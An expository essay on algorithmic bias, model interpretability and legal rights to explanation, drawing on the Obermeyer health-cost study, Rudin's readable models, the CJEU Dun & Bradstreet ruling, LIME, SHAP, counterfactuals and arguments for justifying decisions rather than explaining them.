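The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to have the same expected costs, and so to get the same score. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers looked to other causes for the cost gap, such as difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

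In both medical cases, the care patients received distorted the recorded outcomes. Asthma patients received more care and died less often, while Black patients received less care and cost less, so both groups seemed to need less help than they did. The asthma distortion appeared in a single graph that a doctor could recognise as wrong, but the distortion in the care-management score was spread across the cost data, and the model had no term for race that could show it.

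If the developers had published a perfect account of how the score worked, with a graph for every input, it would presumably have shown that diagnoses and past bills raised the expected cost. A doctor would have found this reasonable. She would have needed health records broken down by race to discover that expected cost was a poor proxy for need. Philosophers have since used the study to argue that people should demand justification for algorithms' decisions rather than transparency.

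Obermeyer's team had the rare advantage of knowing what the developers had trained the score to predict, so they could trace the bias to its cause. But the target alone had not alarmed people in the industry. A Society of Actuaries evaluation of ten such algorithms had measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Cost was also a defensible choice, since sicker patients generally cost more and the programmes aimed partly to save money.

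To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three models in the same way, each on a different target. The figures below describe the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
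| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing only the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the models remained fairly similar at finding expensive or sick people. Even the best figure, 26.7 per cent, is well below the 46.5 per cent in the simulation, partly because the simulation sorted patients by their actual health, which a real model has to predict.

A count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for need. It probably misses conditions in people who rarely see a doctor, so it could understate need among the same patients whose costs were too low. The programmes also assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, which might not be true of every patient.

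The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It measured 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758, by training the existing model design on a mixture of health and cost, without making the model more readable.

### Rudin's case for readable models

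The best-known argument for readable models is about decisions like these. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models people can read, rather than opaque models with post-hoc explanations. She says an explanation that matched an opaque model completely could replace it, so if people still need the model, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, users can't tell whether their own case is in the other 10 per cent.

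An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly while relying on different inputs from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's formula describes a trend in the scores but not how COMPAS calculates them.

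She compares COMPAS with a readable model that is about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

- male and aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

The model predicts no arrest for anyone else. A learning algorithm found these rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, for instance, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

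A short model also gives people fewer chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one.

Rudin proposes that governments consider banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal is to require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable alternatives are.

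The main reply is that a readable model can still predict the wrong target. The three rules predict arrest, a proxy for committing a crime. As Obermeyer and colleagues point out, crime figures also reflect how closely the police watch different groups. Someone could memorise the rules in a minute and still not know how many offenders the police missed. Neither of Rudin's proposals would fix this, because both compare how well models predict the same target. If a health system replaced its care-management score with a readable model that predicted cost equally well, the bias would remain.

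Rudin could answer that people find it easier to spot and debate bias in a readable model. This is a good reason to prefer one, other things being equal, but a readable model helps most when the fault is in a relation it has learned, as with asthma. If a clerk has mistyped an input, someone has to compare it with the original record, and if the target is wrong, someone needs data on the outcome that matters.

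The fault can also lie in how people use a score. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, so judges are supposed to consider that separately, but Rudin suspects many don't know this. Judges who read the model would see what it leaves out, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give the charge.

### Do readable models lose accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data are tables of meaningful inputs such as age and blood pressure. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of one another on a fixed dataset. Her team made larger gains by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again.

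The pneumonia results support her. Caruana's team measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. The additive model with pairs scored 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, an opaque method that combines many small decision trees. The comparison did not include neural networks, but the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the new model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s.

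More recent results are mixed. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) notes that additive models built from neural networks often do worse than boosted trees and other models that need not be additive. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when the data depend mainly on interactions among many inputs. For example, if a drug harmed only elderly patients with both weak kidneys and low potassium, a model limited to single inputs and pairs could not represent that pattern exactly. The same paper finds that additive models are competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets.

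Some developers instead try to make a neural network readable. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its network matched the opaque models on two datasets and fell slightly below boosted trees on another. These are the developers' own results, and some comparisons use figures from other papers that used different training procedures.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers far more data (216 datasets), but it compares sixteen readable methods with one another rather than with opaque ones. An additive method and one that searches for a formula did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as death or arrest, no method was consistently best, and the researchers could not reliably predict from a dataset's characteristics which one would do best. To find out whether a readable model will be accurate enough for its patients, a hospital therefore has to train one and compare, which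 is close to what Rudin's weaker proposal would require.

### Do they help people catch errors?

The pneumonia study is good evidence that experts can find errors by reading a model. But these experts had built the model and already knew about the asthma problem, so the study is weaker evidence that a busy doctor would find a new error. To test this directly, researchers could plant a fault in a model, show the graphs to only half of a group of doctors, and count how many in each half find it.

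*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* judges readability by measures such as the size of a decision tree rather than by human ratings, which are subjective. Tree size is also a proxy, because a doctor can overlook a mistake in a small tree.

Larger models are harder to inspect, however. Caruana's team also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, too many to discuss one by one, so the team examined three patients and showed the six terms that raised each one's risk the most. These lists would have left out any term that wrongly *lowered* the risk, as asthma did in the pneumonia model.

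In a talk on the pneumonia work, Caruana (2017) insisted that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it, however well it does on test data. Developers of readable models do not claim that readability makes their rules sound. *FlagGAM* (2026) describes a model that could be useful in healthcare and credit screening, but warns that the model's rules may reflect bias, measurement errors or how the data was sampled.

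Like graphs, similar past cases can make a prediction readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) discusses models that base each prediction on such cases, which doctors and lawyers already use to check their decisions. A doctor who looked up the cases behind an asthma patient's low score would find people who had survived pneumonia. If their records mentioned intensive care, she might work out why.

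Doctors already reviewed patients for the care-management programme, but they corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled the same proportion at each score but picked the patients at random, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent. If it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score, the figure would have been 26.9 per cent. The doctors had background information about their patients but no graphs of how the score worked. Graphs of expected cost would probably not have helped them much, but a prediction of each patient's health beside the score might have.

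## A refused phone contract: how much explanation European law requires

The doctors and researchers in the two medical cases could study the model, its data or both. The people a model scores usually have access to neither, and often learn only that they were refused.

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, whom the courts call CK, a contract that cost €10 a month. It did so because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's creditworthiness. CK tried to find out how the company had rated her, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. Its ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets out how much a company has to explain.

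### What Dun & Bradstreet told her

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also lets her request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

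The phone operator refused the contract, but Dun & Bradstreet calculated the score. The Court had dealt with this arrangement in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. It decided that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party, in the words of the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract.

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain to CK the logic behind her score. The company went to court, arguing that its trade secrets entitled it to disclose nothing more. The company had given her the score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. Dun & Bradstreet still disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which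 was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

CK sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. He or she listed four things:

- the personal data behind the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor;
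- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when a score treats everyone in their thirties alike.

The expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. She could then have checked whether the explanation she received fitted other people's results.

She had good reason to want a check. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unfit for a commitment of €10 a month. If "equal weighting" accurately described any calculation, it was apparently not the one that led to the refusal.

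The Vienna court sent the Court of Justice six sets of questions. It asked what makes information meaningful, whether the person must be able to verify it, and what happens when it contains trade secrets or other people's data.

### The procedure actually applied

The Court of Justice began with the wording of Article 15, which differs between the EU's languages. The Dutch word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful", the Romanian one to "relevant" and the Spanish one to "significant", while the English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The judges took all these meanings to apply together. For "logic", they drew on the Czech and Polish versions, which use words for "procedure" and "principles".

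The judges reasoned that a person can't usefully contest a decision without knowing what led to it, so Article 15(1)(h) has to give her enough information to do so. In paragraph 66 they concluded that she can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. The explanation has to be concise, intelligible and easy to access.

A company can't meet this standard by sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough (paragraph 59). If a neural network had scored her, Dun & Bradstreet could have printed out its weights and a record of every multiplication, which would have been a complete and faithful account that she couldn't use. A complicated model does not relieve the company of its duty to explain. The judges did not rule out including a formula in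 an explanation, and one as short as the three-term loan score might help.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must also be faithful. A simple account of how credit scoring generally works would be concise and intelligible, but it would not describe what happened to CK. The Court took a similar approach to her two conflicting results. She was entitled to see the credit profile that the operator had received. If it differed from the one she had been sent, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had obtained the result the operator relied on.

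It is less clear how she could tell whether the new explanation was faithful. The Vienna court had suggested that access would be useless if companies could give false information that nobody could check. The Court of Justice confirmed that people can check their own personal data, but it did not adopt the expert's list or give CK a separate right to test the company's account against other cases. In terms of the four requirements for checking a system's reasons, the ruling entitles her to a faithful account of what produced the output, but not necessarily to evidence that the account is faithful.

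The Court also did not consider whether the score was fair. If the real profile had rated CK badly because of her address, Dun & Bradstreet could have satisfied Article 15(1)(h) by telling her this clearly, along with how much difference the address made. She would then have had to argue under another rule that her address should not count. According to the English headline of heise online's *ECJ*, credit agencies must "justify" their decisions, which is more than the judges required. CK had a right only to an explanation, though she could use it to start an argument about whether the decision was justified.

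### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

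This could partly make up for CK's difficulty in checking the account. An official with the formula and a set of other people's scores could do the comparison that the expert had in mind, even if CK never saw them. But the procedure is meant to decide on disclosure, so the check depends on whether the official thinks to do it and has the expertise. Arthur Cox advises companies to have a simple explanation ready, in the hope that they won't have to disclose technical details at all. If this works, people outside the company may never get to compare the explanation with the model.

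### A straight line through a curved score

How can a company explain a complicated score in a few sentences? One common answer is to fit a small linear formula with LIME. A small example shows what the result can and can't tell an applicant. Suppose a bank replaces its loan score with this one:

score = income − (debt × debt) ÷ 25

Both amounts are in thousands of pounds, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 30 or more. The score is curved because debt does little harm when small but much more as it grows. Anna and Ben apply, and the bank refuses both.

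| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £26,000 | £50,000 |
| Debt | £5,000 | £25,000 |
| Score | 26 − 1 = 25 | 50 − 25 = 25 |

To explain Anna's result, LIME invents many applicants who resemble her, with slightly different incomes and debts, and runs the bank's model on each. It then fits a straight-line formula to the scores, giving more weight to the invented applicants who are most like her. It does not need to know the bank's formula. If the invented applicants are all very close to the real one, the two fitted formulas are approximately:

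- Anna: score = income − 0.4 × debt + 1
- Ben: score = income − 2 × debt + 25

For Anna, £1,000 of income matters more than £1,000 of debt, while for Ben debt matters twice as much as income. LIME would therefore give income as the main reason for Anna and debt for Ben, although they have the same score from the same model. This is legitimate because they are at different points on the curve, but neither explanation describes how the bank scores people in general. Anna's formula, applied to Ben, would give him a score of 41, and he would get the loan.

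A fitted formula can mislead the person it was made for. According to Ben's formula, he needs to pay off £2,500 to gain the missing five points, but he actually needs to pay off about £2,640. If he pays off only £2,500 and reapplies, his real score will be 29.75 and the bank will refuse him again. The error is small because the curve is gentle, but a neural network's curve can bend much more sharply.

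The result also depends on how widely LIME samples around the applicant. If it generates made-up applicants with debts spread evenly between nothing and £50,000 and weights them equally, the debt term in Anna's formula becomes −2, the same as Ben's, and the main reason for her refusal changes from income to debt. Yet if she paid off everything she owes, her score would rise by only one point. Two analysts could run the same method on the same refusal and give her different reasons, and she could not tell which to believe.

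SHAP, another widely used method, divides the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs. It considers the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score. The reference is usually an average over many people, but this example uses one imaginary applicant who earns £40,000, owes £10,000 and scores 36. Anna and Ben each score 11 points less than she does. SHAP attributes −14 points to Anna's income and +3 to her debt, and +10 to Ben's income and −21 to his debt.

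SHAP counts Anna's debt in her favour because she owes less than the imaginary applicant, although her LIME formula counted it against her. Both results are correct, since LIME estimates what would happen if her debt changed a little, while SHAP compares her with that applicant. A bank that told her only that her debt had "contributed positively" would leave out the comparison on which that statement depends.

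The Court of Justice did not discuss either method. A fitted formula is concise, but the bank did not use it to score anyone, so it may not describe the procedure "actually applied". The bank would at least have to check that the formula's results stay close to the real scores in the range that matters to the applicant.

### What would have changed the answer

In paragraph 62, the judges suggested that the Vienna court might find it enough for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This other kind of explanation is called a *counterfactual explanation*. For instance, Anna would have scored 30 and got the loan if her income had been £5,000 higher.

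Unlike a fitted formula, a counterfactual of this kind is exactly true of the model, and the bank can confirm it by rerunning the model with the new figure. The applicant needs no mathematics to understand it, and the bank doesn't have to reveal how the model works. Programs usually find one by searching for the smallest change to the applicant's data that reverses the decision.

But several counterfactuals can be true at once. Ben would also have got the loan with £5,000 more income, with about £2,640 less debt, or with some combination of the two. Which change is smallest depends on how you compare a pound of income with a pound of debt. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the right choice depends on what the person wants to do with the answer.

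Someone who wants a better result next time needs *recourse*, meaning advice on what to change, while someone who thinks the decision was wrong needs grounds for demanding that the company revoke it. Huang and Grote call providing those grounds *contestability*. For them, the grounds must show a serious possibility of error, enough to make the company review the decision, but need not prove that it should be overturned.

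These purposes usually call for different counterfactuals. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, whom an automated system rejects for a job. The smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience, which he can work on. He would also have been hired if he were white, which gives him a reason to challenge the rejection. People generally can't change the characteristics that employers are forbidden to consider, so a program designed to give practical advice will tend to leave out evidence of discrimination.

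The company has little incentive to correct this. Advice on how to succeed next time can benefit both the company and the applicant, but a successful challenge may cost the company money and hurt its reputation. Post-hoc explanations can be made to mislead people, and a company that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging ones.

Disclosing the effect of every possible change to an applicant's characteristics would take a lot of work. A company might reject a woman who isn't white, and changing only her race or only her sex might make no difference, even though the company would have hired a white man with the same record. To rule out discrimination, someone has to check the effect of changing her race, her sex, and both together. Three such yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

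Even the right counterfactual is often only part of a case. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was turned away from low-skilled service jobs after an algorithm took account of his personality test. If a better test result would have got him an interview, that is useful evidence, but he would still have to show that his illness affected the test and was irrelevant to the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. The same counterfactual would be much less help to an applicant without such reports.

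A model can also be wrong about someone without using any forbidden characteristic. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The pattern is sensible because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to argue that the pattern does not fit him, provided he knows enough about diet, anaemia and his own condition to see why.

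Counterfactuals are a poor way to find simple mistakes in someone's data. If a bank has overstated a mortgage applicant's debt, she might notice when told that she would have been accepted with a smaller debt, because the smaller figure is what she actually owes. But the bank might tell her about her income instead, and she might notice nothing. It would be easier to show her the record and let her correct it. The Court of Justice treats access to the record as a separate right, which comes from the opening words of Article 15(1) and does not depend on an explanation of the logic.

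Huang and Grote suggest letting people query a model several times with their own questions, helped by a case worker who knows the law and the statistics. The applicant in the postcode example could have asked what her score would have been if she lived across the road, and learned that she would have got the loan. The number of questions would need a limit, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or work out sensitive information from it. Case workers also cost money, and well-off applicants may be better at using what they learn to improve their scores.

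This would help people whom a company had refused because of a recorded characteristic, but it would help less when a model had been trained to predict a bad proxy. A Black patient who asked what her care-management score would have been if she were white would have got the same number, and no other change to her data would have revealed that the training target was wrong. Huang and Grote put this kind of problem under "justification", meaning whether anyone should use the model at all, and leave it mainly to experts and auditors.

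### How courts have used the ruling

German courts have since had to decide what an explanation should contain. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) ruled for a woman who had applied to several banks for loans of about €2,500 to €3,000 and been refused by all of them. The court ordered SCHUFA to disclose each score it had sent the banks, the data behind it, and what the score would have been without each item of data. The judges took the idea for this last requirement from paragraph 62.

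For debt, this is easy to calculate. Without it, Anna's score would rise from 25 to 26 and Ben's from 25 to 50, so Ben would learn that he was refused because of his debt, and Anna that hers made little difference. Leaving out income makes less sense. If the bank enters zero, Anna scores −1 and learns only that people with no income don't get loans. To produce a useful figure, the bank has to choose some other income, and the result will depend on which one it chooses, just as SHAP's results depended on the reference applicant.

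The Bayreuth judges also anticipated that removing items one at a time could hide their combined effect. Suppose a score falls by 20 points if someone has missed any payments, and an applicant has missed two. Removing either one from the calculation would not change the score, so the list would show no effect for either. The order therefore requires SCHUFA to group similar items that make no difference individually, and to give the score without the whole group.

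The court considered this form of explanation sufficiently clear mainly because it would help people avoid behaviour that lowers their scores. Huang and Grote call this recourse. The Court of Justice had instead emphasised the right to contest a decision. The woman in Bayreuth tried to contest various data, including her addresses, but mostly failed because the court accepted SCHUFA's denial that it had used them. SCHUFA did use the number of times she had moved. The court allowed this based on SCHUFA's undisputed statement that people who move often are more likely to be unreachable or to miss payments. She received €3,000 for the powerlessness she felt because of the secrecy. The judges thought the banks might well have refused her even if SCHUFA had followed the rules.

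An administrative court in Wiesbaden required more explanation in late 2025. A woman's loan application had failed after SCHUFA gave her a score of about 86 per cent, which counted as a "significantly increased to high risk". The local data protection authority had accepted SCHUFA's general description of its methods. According to IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), the court found that she was entitled to an individual account of which data SCHUFA had used and how, and that the authority had to take action, though SCHUFA could keep its algorithm secret.

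PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* adds that SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence, explain how changes would affect the score, and clarify why the data it used help predict whether someone will repay. This last duty goes beyond explanation in the sense used here and requires part of a justification. If SCHUFA tells an applicant that frequent moves lowered her score, it must also give her a reason to think that moves help predict repayment. But it may withhold the make-up of its comparison groups and the repayment data behind its estimates, so she can learn SCHUFA's reason but not check it. The court allowed an appeal.

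SCHUFA announced a more readable score in April 2025. PPC Land reports that it uses twelve criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, with published points that people can add up themselves. This should make many of the arguments about explanation unnecessary, but it won't settle which criteria are acceptable. A German draft law would do that, and Bitkom (2026), an association of digital companies, criticised it for banning address data from credit scoring without exceptions.

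Judges also disagree about when people are entitled to an explanation. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, lower courts in Germany have generally been quick to find that a score determined the lender's decision. The Bayreuth court presumed this because banks pay for the scores. But LG München II (2025), another regional court, held that an agency need not explain its logic if there is no automated decision under Article 22, and accepted that the agency could keep its algorithm secret. In OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), a higher court took the view that creating a score and passing it on does not trigger Article 22 if someone else then makes an independent decision.

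Austrian rulings are also mixed. The privacy organisation noyb (2025) published a decision against companies that had failed to give a man understandable information about the logic of an automated decision. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, set aside a ruling that had favoured a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had found that the credit agency's customers generally relied on its scores. The higher court required a finding that someone had made a specific decision about this man and that it had seriously affected him.

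CK knew that the operator had refused her because of her credit rating. An applicant who is refused without reasons may need the explanation to find out whether a score was responsible, but has to show that it was before she can demand the explanation. The Bayreuth court's presumption avoids this difficulty, since the agency can ask its customers how they used the score and the applicant usually can't. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may change, because the European Commission proposed amending them in November 2025.

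### American lenders and the four reasons

American law gives loan applicants less detail than European law does, but it covers human and automated decisions alike, so applicants do not have to prove that a computer decided. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send an *adverse-action notice*, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them.

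The reasons have to be specific, so a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or to reach the required score. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Anna's notice might read "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and Ben's "excessive obligations in relation to income". Both phrases come from the rule's sample form.

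A lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. In the commentary's example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It also does not have to give numbers, so Ben would not learn how much debt to pay off. European law gives CK a broader right to an account of the procedure.

The commentary is stricter about faithfulness. A lender that uses a scoring system can list only factors that the system scored, and it can't omit any of the main reasons. It has to disclose the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The applicant may receive a truthful reason that looks absurd, and the lender doesn't have to defend it in the notice. The same Act prohibits discrimination, but an applicant has to establish it separately.

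American lenders also have to choose whom to compare a refused applicant with. One method the commentary accepts is to calculate the average points for each factor among applicants who only just passed, and report the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below that average. Another is to compare her with the average of all applicants. As with SHAP, the order of the reasons can depend on which group the lender uses, and the applicant does not normally learn which it was.

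### When a person makes the final decision

Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers some of the people whom Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain *high-risk* AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If she believes the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can request "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, as well as many uses in hiring, education and public benefits.

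Article 86 can apply even if the decision isn't fully automated. If an employee of the phone company had considered CK's score before refusing her, a court might have found that Article 22 did not apply, but Article 86 still could. CK could then have asked the phone company for an explanation, because the duty would fall on the operator rather than on Dun & Bradstreet. Where EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does for fully automated decisions, people have to use that law instead.

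Explaining the system's role also differs from explaining its logic. The operator might say that it refuses anyone whose score is below a certain level unless an employee finds a good reason to make an exception, and that the employee found none. CK would then know how much depended on the score and where a human could have intervened, but not why the score was low. The operator may not know either, since it bought the score from someone else. Courts have not yet settled how much it would have to find out.

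Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a lawyer could argue that the postponement does not affect it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed chapter. A customer may therefore have to wait until December 2027 to be confident that she can use Article 86 when an employee refuses her based on a credit score.

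## A place in the kidney queue: justifying a decision without opening the model

European law entitles CK to learn how a company arrived at her credit score, but not why anyone should accept it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that a right to a justification, rather than a right to an explanation, is what matters to people like her.

Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, who needs a kidney transplant. There are too few kidneys, and an automated system has put him fairly low in the queue. Tom demands to know why. The hospital could run LIME or SHAP on the system and tell him which inputs seem to have counted against him. Babic and colleagues think he should instead hear moral reasons for his place, and that people can find these reasons without knowing what happened inside the model.

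### The argument in seven steps

Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. To explain a decision is to give its motivating reason.
2. LIME and SHAP promise this, but the model did not use the simpler formula that they produce.
3. So LIME and SHAP do not explain the decision.
4. A readable model would explain itself, but developers often can't find one that performs as well on images, genetic data or electronic health records.
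5. A justification needs only normative reasons, which need not have influenced the model.
6. People can find normative reasons by looking at whom the decisions help and harm, and at how the process treats them, and then judging whether this is morally acceptable. They do not have to open the model.
7. People can reasonably trust something they don't understand.

Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

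The supporting example for the seventh step comes from ordinary medicine. People have trusted paracetamol for decades, although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Trust in drugs comes from clinical trials and the agencies that approve the drugs, and it would disappear if the public thought those agencies didn't care about patients' safety.

Babic and colleagues add that understanding a system is not enough to make people trust it. They imagine a simple, transparent rule for allocating organs that weighs all the proper factors correctly but reduces a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understands this rule will trust it less.

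This is an odd example to use against transparency, because patients who read the rule rightly stop trusting it. Suppose a neural network contained the same penalty, and it cut a red sports car owner's chance of getting a kidney within a year from 20 per cent to 18. An auditor who could study only the outcomes would first have to think of recording what patients drive, and would then need records of about 3,000 such owners to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that understanding can be enough for *distrust*, but someone deciding whether to trust a system needs to know about its faults.

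The second and fourth steps are also hasty. Babic and colleagues are right that a fitted formula can mislead, as Anna's did when applied to Ben. But a counterfactual comes from rerunning the actual model, so it gives a true but partial account of what drove the output, without anyone needing to open the model. People can therefore learn something about a model's motivating reasons even when it is too complex to read.

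### Reasons for Tom's place

The hospital would justify Tom's place by comparing the expected benefits and harms of putting him there with those of putting other patients there. It would consider how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and whether he could cope with major surgery. It might also compare how many years of good health each patient could expect to gain. The hospital may also hold that a patient's race or religion must not count, whatever the consequences.

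Babic and colleagues then describe an extreme queue of 100 patients. The first 50 are white, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. The other 50, including Tom in 57th place, are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health. This order seems hard to justify. The hospital might claim that it drew the places at random, so everyone had the same chance. Babic and colleagues think a random draw could be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency, but would normally be wrong for kidneys. They do not decide whether a justification should appeal to the process, the outcomes or both, because they suspect the answer varies by field.

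If the process matters, somebody has to establish what it was. A fair draw would put all the white patients ahead of all the Black patients about once in 10²⁹ queues, so Tom would have every reason to disbelieve the hospital if it said the draw was fair. He might believe the hospital if the queue looked less suspicious, but the draw would justify his place only if it had really happened. Part of the justification would therefore be an explanation of what produced the queue.

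The same thing happens in the paper's example of a flu outbreak. A hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first, and later finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may still be sound if the white patients are sicker, but it is much harder to justify if the hospital is worse at recognising how ill Black patients are. The hospital has to find out which is true before it can defend itself, though it might find out by examining patients rather than the model.

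Sometimes explaining a model's prediction doesn't help anyone decide what to do with it. Researchers at Stanford built a neural network that predicts which patients will die within three to twelve months. A doctor could explain such a prediction perfectly and still be unsure whether to tell the patient, who might prefer not to know.

Babic and colleagues want justifications for only some outputs. A patient refused scarce medical care may have a right to one, but justifying each prediction in high-speed financial trading would make little sense. For decisions in between, people could apply for a justification, somewhat as they appeal to a higher court. Having to give reasons exposes decision-makers to criticism, lets society reconsider a policy, and shows respect for the person who loses out. Babic and colleagues admit that people can produce false justifications, but think even these give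 critics something to examine.

### A second model that argues for the first

Babic and colleagues want humans to justify the decisions, because facts alone don't determine which moral principle should come first. They also reject opinion polls as a substitute, since slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had supported it.

Other defenders of justification propose automating it by pairing an opaque model with a second model trained on the relevant subjects, including moral philosophy. The second model writes an argument that the first model's output is correct, but need not describe how the first model produced it. A doctor or bank employee reads the argument and decides whether to accept the recommendation.

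Their example is a man with late-stage cancer. His doctor favours chemotherapy, which might give him a few more years but would probably cause nausea and mouth ulcers. The first model recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnic group. The second model's explanation is that he comes from a culture in which food is very important, and that the treatment would stop him enjoying it. Enjoying food is what matters most to him. The doctor had typed his background into the notes but had overlooked it. If she had learned only that the model relied on his ethnicity, she might have rejected good advice.

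The argument helps the doctor even though it does not describe the first model's calculation. But she still has to ask the patient about food, because plenty of people from the same culture would choose the extra years.

A critic could object that the argument is unnecessary and that a doctor should follow the most reliable system. Suppose system A is right 99 per cent of the time and offers no arguments, while system B is right 80 per cent of the time and gives an argument with every answer. The critic would side with A whenever the two disagree. Those who defend the use of arguments reply that the doctor should follow B if its argument shows conclusively that this is one of the 1 per cent of cases A gets wrong.

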